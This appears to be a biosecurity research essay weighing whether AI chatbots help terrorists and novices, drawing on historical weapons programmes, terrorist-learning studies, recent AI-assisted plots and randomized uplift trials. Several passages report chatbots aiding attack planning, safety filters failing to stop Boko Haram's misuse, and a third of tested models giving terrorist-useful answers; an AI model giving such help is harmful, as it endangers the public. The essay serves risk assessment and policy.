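Al-Qaeda tried to solve the problem of skill by hiring scientists. Its second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, found at least two for a biological weapons program in Afghanistan, including Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain. According to the Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda's Anthrax Scientist*, Sufaat had earned a bachelor's degree in biological sciences in California in 1987, and a senior operative introduced him to Zawahiri.

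Three accounts differ on how far the two men got, but none describes a usable weapon. Harmouch (2026) writes that they set up a laboratory and obtained anthrax bacteria, and that only the American invasion of Afghanistan disrupted their work. The 9/11 Commission, quoted in the Washington Examiner, said more cautiously that Sufaat spent several months "attempting to cultivate anthrax". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which draws on captured documents, refers to a laboratory near Kandahar still under construction.

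The most alarming assessment comes from Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's effort after the September 11 attacks to find out whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction. It appears in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, a timeline that Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2010. He described the biological program to reporters as methodical, professional and "highly compartmentalized". According to the Deccan Herald, he said the two scientists had worked separately and fled when the invasion came, apparently before they had made a weapon.

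Mowatt-Larssen cites compartmentalization as evidence of professionalism, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts it as an obstacle to learning. Both can be right, because keeping two scientists apart protects a program against an informer but also leaves each without a colleague. Although al-Qaeda had an organization, its scientists may have had little of the technical help that an organization can provide. A chatbot might provide some of that help, because a scientist could ask it questions without revealing anything to another member, but its answers might not be good enough.

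Al-Qaeda's effort is weak evidence for any explanation of failure, because the invasion ended it before anyone could know whether a lack of skill would have. Harmouch is right that only the invasion disrupted the work, but the work might still have failed without it. Aum's biological program failed despite having several more years than al-Qaeda's scientists had.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

Starting a week after September 11, 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to NBC News, the *New York Post*, and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The US Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease research institute,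 acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review the science behind the investigation. The committee's main finding is the headline of the National Academies' announcement, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011), in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, report that the committee thought the FBI had overstated the scientific link between material in Ivins's control and the letters. KPBS (2011) also reported that the science was not enough by itself to prove that Ivins was the perpetrator.

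Some headlines overstated the scope of the committee's finding. The committee examined only the scientific evidence, while the Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's behavior and working hours. The review did not clear Ivins or identify another suspect. It leaves the official conclusion possible but less certain than the government had claimed.

If the conclusion is correct, the letters are the clearest example of a skilled person succeeding without a group. Ivins would have needed no followers, no funds from a leader and no division of labor. He would also have avoided some of Aum's problems, since he would have had no subordinates who might mislead him and nobody who might inform on him. This supports the amplifying view, at least its concern about trained individuals.

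A government had trained and employed Ivins for years, however, and he worked among other specialists in a laboratory equipped for the purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the attribution tied the country's own biodefense program to the deadliest biological attack in its history. If Ivins was the attacker, he acted alone, but an organization had already supplied his skill and materials. An outsider with the same knowledge but no such job would have been in a weaker position. The case is therefore better evidence that an individual can carry out an attack using what an institution has given him than that he could do so without one.

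If the conclusion is wrong, nobody knows how many people were behind the letters or what training they had. The case would still prove that a small but deadly biological attack is possible, but we could infer nothing from it about lone actors.

### Know-how that governments could not move

States have had more money, specialists and time than any of these groups, and they too had trouble transferring know-how between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists designed at an institute in Russia. They sent the protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the weapon from them. Production took five years to achieve, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the Russian institute came to work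 beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took three additional years of testing, and the result still differed from the original. The paper also reports that another site could not produce a Soviet smallpox weapon until its designers came to help.

The staff at Stepnogorsk were trained and had detailed documents and the support of a superpower, so a lack of written information was clearly not what held them back. It is harder to know what the visiting scientists contributed. They presumably demonstrated techniques in person and shared working habits, and they may also have answered questions that the documents did not cover, which an AI model might also do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account does not separate these two kinds of help, so Stepnogorsk is strong evidence against relying on documents but weaker evidence against relying on an adviser who can respond.

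Management affected how well states used the knowledge they had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the American and Soviet programs and concluded in a 2012 article that gathering the relevant information and expertise is not enough to guarantee success. According to an Arms Control Association review of her book, scientists in the American program before 1969 could share what they knew and try new ideas, while secrecy in the Soviet program after 1972 divided knowledge among people who could not combine it. The Soviet Union had to hide its program because it had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

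Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, the prospect of an inspection or police visit could make a program stop work for a time, move its equipment, and perhaps destroy documents and part of its stock. A team that has to stop and relocate loses practice as well as property. Export controls can cause similar delays, because a covert program has to buy from many different suppliers and then make the purchases work together, which exposes further gaps in its knowledge. A rich state can absorb these delays more easily than a cult can, and a cult more easily than an individual, but an individual has less to hide and may never attract inspectors.

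### Where the cases fall

The table places each case by its organization and its skill at the task in question.

| Case | Skill at the task | Organization | Result | What was missing or went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Partial | Strong but badly run | No known casualties | Hands-on skill, judgment, honest reporting, uninterrupted time |
| Aum, chemical | Higher | The same | 20 deaths in two sarin attacks, 1 in an assassination | Judgment, uninterrupted time |
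| Rajneeshees | Modest | Strong | About 750 ill, no deaths | Little, for a limited aim |
| Al-Qaeda | Some trained recruits | Strong but compartmentalized | No known weapon | Time, and possibly skill |
| 2001 letters, if Ivins sent them | High | None in the attack, though an institution had trained him | 5 deaths | Little, for a small attack |
| Soviet production at Stepnogorsk | High | Strong | Years of delay | The designers' know-how |

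Aum's biological program failed despite the group's money and organization, so those don't guarantee success. If the attribution of the letters is correct, a group isn't always necessary either. But these cases don't establish how often each kind of attacker succeeds, which we would need to know to compare individuals with groups.

### How far the record supports the barrier view

Bleek counts only two known attempts by anyone outside a government to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's, which apparently harmed nobody, and the 2001 letters, which killed five people. Even a longer run of failures would leave the true success rate very uncertain. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Ten failures in ten independent attempts would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a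 success rate as high as about one in four.

There may also be attempts that nobody knows about. The authorities did not notice Aum's early biological attacks at the time. Police took samples after neighbors complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. If Aum had given up before it turned to sarin, the largest known private biological weapons program might never have been discovered. Undetected failures would strengthen the barrier view if they could be counted, but successes can go unrecognized too. Health officials at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and learned that it was deliberate about a year later, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former aides.

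People learned most of what they know about these projects afterward. The former Aum leaders were describing events from about two decades earlier, and as prisoners they may have had reasons to play down what they did or shift the blame. Analysts have explained one of the biological failures as bungling, a trial run or sabotage, and the surviving evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, called the literature "a case study in the serial propagation of misinformation". Danzig and colleagues improved on it by interviewing participants, but their conclusions still depend on the participants' memories.

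People have also drawn opposite lessons from Aum's weapons work. At US Senate hearings in 1995, the weapons expert Kyle Olson argued that if such an unsophisticated group could make these weapons in secret, others could too (Reader 2012, *Globally Aum*). Six years later, Rosenau took Aum's failure as a sign of how hard the task is. They were partly talking about different things, since Olson meant both chemical and biological weapons and Rosenau meant biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In July 1995, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator predicted that such attacks would happen repeatedly. The political scientist David Rapoport was among a minority who thought this badly mistaken and wanted the government to stay focused on conventional weapons. Reader notes that strategic specialists later debated whether fixation on Aum had led the United States to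 underestimate ordinary methods before September 11.

The absence of a wave of copycats supports the skeptics' view, but the reason for it is unclear. Perhaps everyone who tried failed because the task was too hard. Most violent groups may also have preferred guns and bombs, which they already knew how to use. If so, Sandbrink's point that AI may encourage more people to try would matter even if the task stayed just as hard.

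None of the documented projects was run by an untrained person working alone, the kind of attacker that the argument about AI centers on. The nearest example is Breivik. Brent and McKelvey cite his success with explosives as evidence against the barrier view. His manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek found no evidence that he had obtained anthrax or the ability to make and spread it. We can't tell from this whether he was incapable of doing so or never seriously tried.

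## How terrorists learn practical skills

Biological and chemical weapons projects are too rare to show how violent people usually learn. Bombings and shootings are much more common, and researchers have interviewed both militants and the police and intelligence officers who pursued them. Most of this research predates chatbots. It suggests that written instructions are only a start and people become competent through practice, usually with help from someone more experienced.

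### What manuals leave out

In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried and failed to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow. Two years earlier, four men with much less education had killed themselves and 52 other people on London's trains and a bus. The terrorism researcher Michael Kenney compares the two plots in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), and concludes that well-educated people don't necessarily make good terrorists. He had spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing militants and dozens of officials.

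Kenney distinguishes between the Greek terms *techne* and *mētis*. *Techne* is technical knowledge that someone can write down in small, explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Mētis* is know-how that people gain through practice, and it varies from place to place. It resembles tacit knowledge, but Kenney puts more weight on knowing the local area. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda originally wanted them as pilots, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California and needed help from English-speaking residents. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. Several of the 2004 Madrid train bombers had been drug traffickers, and they used the contacts and habits of that trade.

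A chatbot could now supply some of this know-how. It can translate a lease or explain how renting works in a foreign country, but it can't give anyone a smuggler's contacts. The comparison between the doctors and the 2005 bombers is also less clear because two of the bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney thinks the training only added to what they knew from growing up in Britain, but they may still have succeeded partly because somebody taught them.

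Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, challenged the common belief that terrorists can rely on the internet for operational knowledge. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, had asked whether jihadist websites amounted to a virtual training camp. She found a vast amount of training literature but few organized efforts by al-Qaeda to teach with it. She called the internet a "resource bank" that self-radicalized sympathizers mostly ran and used themselves. Some online jihadists later set up e-learning courses in bomb-making. Stenersen (2013), in *'Bomb-making for beginners'*, found that these attracted a lot of interest but few active participants.

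Her more recent article, *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, describes two changes over ten years. Training material had become easier to learn from, which particularly helped lone actors study by themselves. Interactive training seemed to have become rarer, although some of it had probably moved to encrypted apps. Stenersen considered interaction a potentially powerful method that jihadists had not fully exploited. Chatbots offer interaction without anyone having to organize a course.

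Before chatbots, online study mostly supplemented contact with other people. The 231 people covered in *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* used the internet heavily to meet sympathizers and to learn about what they intended to do, but there was little sign that this replaced offline contact. *Are U.S. Based Jihadi Inspired Terrorists Transitioning Away from Physical Training Camps*, a thesis on cases from 2001 to 2016, also describes online learning as a supplement. However, the criminologist Paul Gill and colleagues found in 2017 that extreme-right offenders were significantly more likely than jihadist-inspired ones to learn online. One possible reason is that jihadists had more camps and veterans to learn from.

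### What a group adds

*Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a RAND study by Brian Jackson and colleagues, examines how terrorist groups learn through five cases: Aum Shinrikyo, the Lebanese movement Hizballah, the Southeast Asian jihadist group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, and the radical environmentalists of the Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front. It divides learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it to the members who need it, and storing it. For example, IRA members who used a weapon could see when it failed, but that information had to reach the group's engineers before anyone could improve the design.

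A group can give a beginner a teacher, a place to practice, a chance to learn from failure, and knowledge that remains when any one member is lost. AI could replace some of these much more easily than others.

Of the help an organized group gives its members, teaching is the easiest for a chatbot to imitate. Kenney's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008) found that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists. A chatbot can answer a learner's questions, but a teacher who is present can also watch the learner and notice mistakes the learner would not think to mention. A chatbot might be able to do some of this if the learner shares photographs.

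Terrorists have to adapt even good training to local conditions. Hizballah's state sponsors taught it to use antitank missiles in a way that left its fighters exposed to counterattack, so the group had to work out its own methods. A chatbot's advice may have the same weakness, since its only information about the situation comes from the user.

Some terrorists received remote coaching before AI was an option. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore quoted in the Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, describes "virtual planners" in conflict zones who used social media to encourage others to carry out attacks. He thinks lone actors now get some of that support from AI, though he does not think it has replaced human planners.

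Practice is harder to replace because it requires a place, materials and privacy, and can be fatal. Early in the Provisional IRA's campaign, its own bombs killed more of its members than the British Army did. The group could absorb these losses and became safer over time, but a lone beginner would not survive the same mistake. Kenney writes that militants who practice may expose themselves to the police, while those who don't are likely to make mistakes that the police can notice. Some training camps let students fire weapons or set off explosives only on the last day, which protected the camp but left the students with little experience. A chatbot might reduce the amount of practice someone needs by catching errors in a plan, but it can't provide a place to practice.

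Attackers can learn from failure only if they get another chance. On Christmas Eve 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah planted 38 bombs, and almost half of them failed to explode. The group survived and made its later bombs considerably more reliable. A lone attacker is often dead or in prison after the first attempt and can't use what it taught. Some cells are also stopped after one attack. The Madrid bombers killed more than 190 people, but they were so careless that investigators soon identified them, which prevented further attacks and limited what other militants could learn from them. A chatbot could help analyze a failure, but that help is worth much more to people who can try again.

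Large groups can be bad at discussing their failures, too. Patrizio Peci, a leader of Italy's Red Brigades, recalled that when the group was small, its members studied the mistakes that had led to each arrest. After the group grew and split into compartments, a general discussion was almost impossible.

How much the IRA lost when an expert was arrested depended on whether other members shared his knowledge. It relied on an American engineer to develop an antiaircraft missile, and lost the early results when the authorities arrested him. By contrast, when the authorities captured its director of engineering in 1987, other members knew enough to keep improving the group's weapons during his five years in prison. A public chatbot gives everyone general knowledge that no arrest can remove. But it would not normally have information about what a particular cell had learned about its own equipment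 and surroundings, unless a member had recorded this and could pass it on.

General knowledge matters most to movements without a central command. Radical environmentalists published manuals openly so that small, inexperienced groups could act without direction, and reportedly held some training at large gatherings. A chatbot could improve on the manuals but would not replace the gatherings, where people can watch one another work.

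Jackson and colleagues chose groups with a reputation for innovation, so their cases probably overstate how well terrorist groups learn. They mention others that learned badly, such as Bolivia's Tupac Katari Guerrilla Army, which had about 100 members and could not keep going after it lost its leaders. Kenney also found that groups had less of an advantage than one might expect. Some plotters kept their members apart, which stopped beginners from learning from veterans. In other plots, the same few people chose the target, built the bomb and carried out the attack, so nobody had time to become an expert. A chatbot might help such a cell a lot, because the cell has several people but few of the benefits of an organization.

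### Lone attackers compared with groups

A lone attacker can kill more people than a cell. Breivik killed 77 people in 2011, while the four London bombers killed 52 in 2005. But most of Breivik's killings did not depend on bomb-making, the difficult skill he had taught himself. He shot 69 of his victims, and his bomb killed only eight.

Many lone attackers avoid the need for technical skills by using a gun, a knife or a vehicle. On New Year's Day 2025, a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had also left two bombs nearby, but neither exploded. Broekaert and Clarke note that he had used smart glasses to scout the area. This fits a theory they cite from the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that violent extremists usually adopt technology that is cheap, simple and easy to buy.

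If an attacker can already do great harm with a simple method, AI advice on a complicated one may add little. It could even make the attack less deadly if the attacker tries the complicated method and fails. AI would add more if it made a difficult method reliable, or helped with parts of a simple attack that still require judgment, such as avoiding attention.

A fair comparison of lone attackers and groups has to count failed plots as well as completed attacks. It also has to take account of how many people each plot used. Suppose there are 100 plots by individuals and 100 by groups of five, with these results:

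| | Individuals | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths per completed attack | 2 | 10 |
| Deaths per plot | 0.8 | 2 |
| Deaths per person involved | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On these invented figures, a completed group attack kills five times as many people as a completed individual attack, and the average group plot, counting those that fail, kills two and a half times as many as the average individual plot. Yet each individual attacker accounts for twice as many deaths as each group member. If AI allowed 20 more plots of each kind to succeed, individuals would kill 40 more people and groups 200 more. The same improvement in completion rates would therefore add many more deaths from groups, unless there were at least five times as many lone plotters as groups.

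Figures on how many real plots are carried out are hard to interpret because many failures never become known. Someone who plans an attack alone and gives up may leave no trace, while a group that gives up has several members who might later talk. A list of known cases would then miss more abandoned lone plots than abandoned group plots, and make lone attackers look more successful than they are.

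Police lose some of their ways of detecting an attack when the attacker works alone, because they have no messages between members to intercept and no colleagues to recruit as informers. But someone who asks a chatbot for help creates a record and may alert the company that runs it. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend. He took a plea deal, and a court sentenced him in August 2026. It was not a terrorism case, but a terrorist who uses a chatbot in place of an accomplice takes a similar risk.

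### Attackers who consulted chatbots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also mentions a test of 27 AI models by Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third of the models gave answers that the testers thought would help terrorists. These figures show that help is available and that some plotters look for it, but not how useful it is. The number of plots involving AI would rise as more people used chatbots, even if the advice were worthless.

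"Used AI" can also mean different things. The research network VOX-Pol (2015) complained that people used "online radicalisation" for everything from reading about events overseas to posting an attack plan. It cited a distinction between instrumental uses of the internet, such as reconnaissance, and communicative ones, such as publicity. In judging how much AI helps attackers, the instrumental uses matter most. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a database of 2025 plots and attacks whose planners used AI to learn, to create images of the attack they planned, and to refine their tactics in conversation. AI does part of a teacher's job when it helps planners learn and discuss tactics, but the images it creates are a poor substitute for practice.

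Several individual cases have reached the police or the courts:

- In November 2026, a court in Sydney gave a teenager a three-year community sentence for preparing a terrorist attack. According to Hindustan Times' *Teen who admitted planning terror attack in Sydney says he used AI* (2026), the offenses took place in 2024, when he had just turned 14, and he said he had used AI for his plans.
- In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. ICCT reports that the police allege the use of AI in "the potential planning", but that most of the details remain secret.
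- In Massachusetts, prosecutors charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. They said he had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.
- OpenAI faces several lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting in February 2026 at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as described in MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The claims in these lawsuits are allegations, not official findings.

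The public record on these cases contains evidence or allegations that people used chatbots, but no finding that AI changed the outcome. Police and prosecutors seldom need to ask whether someone would have managed just as well with a search engine, because preparing an attack is a crime either way. The Sydney and Montreal cases involved plans, so nobody knows whether the AI's advice would have worked. To judge how much the AI helped, an investigator would have to compare the chatbot's answers with what the person already knew and could easily have found, then check whether the person acted on those answers.

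### Boko Haram's use of AI

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI concerns an organized group, the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge who has studied the group for almost a decade, published it in July 2026. She interviewed former members, who described strong enthusiasm for AI, and found that chatbots' safety filters did not reliably prevent misuse, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that Boko Haram's factions used AI at every stage of military activity, from preparation to review afterward. Foreign jihadists also came to the camps to train selected commanders to use AI, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

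Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarizes Juelich as arguing that AI has become an organizational capability. Her account matches three of the four processes in the RAND study. Boko Haram acquired knowledge of AI from outside, distributed it to selected commanders and used AI to interpret the results of its missions. The organization was still necessary because it taught its members to use AI and could then put the advice into practice.

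The former members thought AI had helped them. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one as telling Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another said the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an operation, and had learned with AI's help that a much smaller, better-coordinated unit sometimes made more sense. Someone with no fighters to command couldn't use that kind of advice.

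Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. But Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though its use of AI remained conventional. News reports date the interviews anywhere from 2023 to 2026, so it is unclear how capable the chatbots were. Boko Haram had also been fighting for well over a decade before it had chatbots, so its members may be crediting AI with some improvements that came from experience.

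## Whether AI advice gives beginners laboratory skill

The former Boko Haram members who credited AI with their improvement could not know how they would have done without it. Controlled trials in biology can compare results with and without AI, and so far they have found a clearer benefit on computer tasks than in the laboratory.

AI may have helped less in the laboratory because the models gave bad advice, the beginners asked poor questions, or the beginners lacked the hands-on skill to act on a good answer. Better models would make fewer mistakes and might give useful answers to poor questions, but beginners would still have to practice the laboratory work.

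### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized controlled trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people from around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many probably knew some biology despite being beginners in the laboratory. Active Site randomly gave 77 participants access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

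The participants worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stood in for creating a virus from its genetic code. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment, and choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

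All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices, and only four people in that group reported occasionally using AI. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without the classifiers that companies add to catch dangerous questions, so the classifiers can't explain a weak result.

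The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded. The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
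| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was large for its field but too small to reliably detect an effect on tasks this hard. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were both near 6%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

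The trial narrows the possible effect of AI more in percentage points than as a ratio. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the difference in success rates, from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. That rules out the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. But their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out. An effect of that size would be serious if many people made the attempt.

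Success was also concentrated in a few people. Completing the core sequence required both DNA assembly and virus production, which in turn required cell culture. If success at DNA assembly and virus production were unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. Part of the reason is that the trial counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failing every task. Some of the others were probably more able or more persistent. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The pattern was nearly as strong in the AI group, so AI doesn't seem to have removed the need for aptitude. The average beginner's results may therefore be a poor guide to what someone like Breivik, who taught himself difficult skills, could do.

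### Signs of a modest benefit

AI helped most with cell culture. The AI group's success rate was 68.8%, against 55.3% for the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment, and because cell culture was only one of several tasks tested.

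The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 86%. These figures deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers added this analysis after the fact, when so few people had succeeded, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

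The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and a group that starts more tasks will tend to stay ahead for several steps. An analysis of how far each person got found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI users advanced further. AI may have been most useful at the start, when a beginner has to choose an approach and work out what it requires. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that early advantage into success, but only if the last steps were no harder for someone relying on AI.

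Even the 5% to 7% of participants who completed the core sequence did not show that they could make a virus by themselves. Active Site provided a working laboratory and the supplies. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to use the product of one in the next, and the DNA task was simpler than it would be in practice. A lone amateur would have to set up a laboratory, get the supplies and do the full work from start to finish, while an organized group might already have a laboratory.

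### Wrong advice at the computer

DNA assembly was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Participants first have to choose the right components and a suitable method at a computer, then work in the laboratory. A language model ought to be most useful in the first step.

Sixty people in the AI group requested supplies, and the trial first coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) finished the task, so it looked as if most of the others had failed for lack of hands-on skill. In their joint SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues checked these codes against the participants' laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested the right components along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used components that could not work together, and another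 four had the right components but used the wrong method. The other 29 could still have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

More people failed because their plan was unworkable (31) than failed after starting with a workable one (17). In their conversations with participants, the models often gave incorrect advice. This weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill was the main reason AI helped so little.

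If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% of them had finished, the AI group would have had about 25 successes, or 32% of its 77 members, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who found a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest. It also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence, and fewer than one in five people produced the virus.

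The reanalyzed figures cover only the AI group, so they can't show whether AI users chose the wrong plan more often than people who used a search engine. The AI group first requested supplies sooner than the search group but was no more likely to request the right supplies. Almost the same proportion of each group finished the task. AI advice on this task seems to have been faster than searching and about as unreliable.

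Models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. So far, the published evidence on the newer models comes from checking their answers and doesn't show how many beginners would succeed with them.

Luca Righetti, who helped lead the Active Site study, wrote in a 2026 essay for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies released four leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. He says adding a model to such a trial is cheap because most of the cost is fixed once the participants are in place.

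### Larger gains on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested beginners on biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one coding task each, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

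The paper's abstract describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The paper labels its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval. A rise from 5% to 17% multiplies the success rate by 3.4 and the odds by about 3.9, and rounding could explain the gap between 3.9 and 4.16. The gain of about 12 percentage points is still large.

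Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that also had expert scores. On a set of virology questions, for example, the novices averaged 28% and the experts 22%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices, according to the paper, had ample time. The results show that AI can let a beginner answer questions that specialists find hard, but they don't show that the beginner has become a specialist.

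AI made no clear difference to one long virology task, in which the novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they think this left less for AI to contribute. A beginner who already has the right document may gain little from a chatbot that would have helped find it. The test result is uncertain, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

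The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write a plan for recreating a virus, a task closer to laboratory work than answering questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio. If 5% of people succeeded without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 20% succeeded with it, or four times as many. If 30% succeeded without AI, 67% would succeed with it, or 2.2 times as many. The institute's report doesn't give the two success rates.

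The institute tested selected plans in a wet lab to check its scoring system, which doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried out their own plans. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have AI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial, because success with AI is evidence of uplift only if fewer people succeed without it. More than half of Active Site's internet group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. Until the institute publishes results for its comparison groups, its finding suggests that beginners don't always fail, but doesn't show how much AI helps them.

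### Poor questions

A good answer helps only if the beginner knows how to ask for it and can recognize it. The computer-based study suggests that beginners failed to get much of what the models could offer. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Some presumably rejected correct answers.

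Novices with AI did better than the models alone on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions. The study presents this as an example of human judgment helping. However, a few participants found the full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Looking up the questions may therefore explain part of the advantage.

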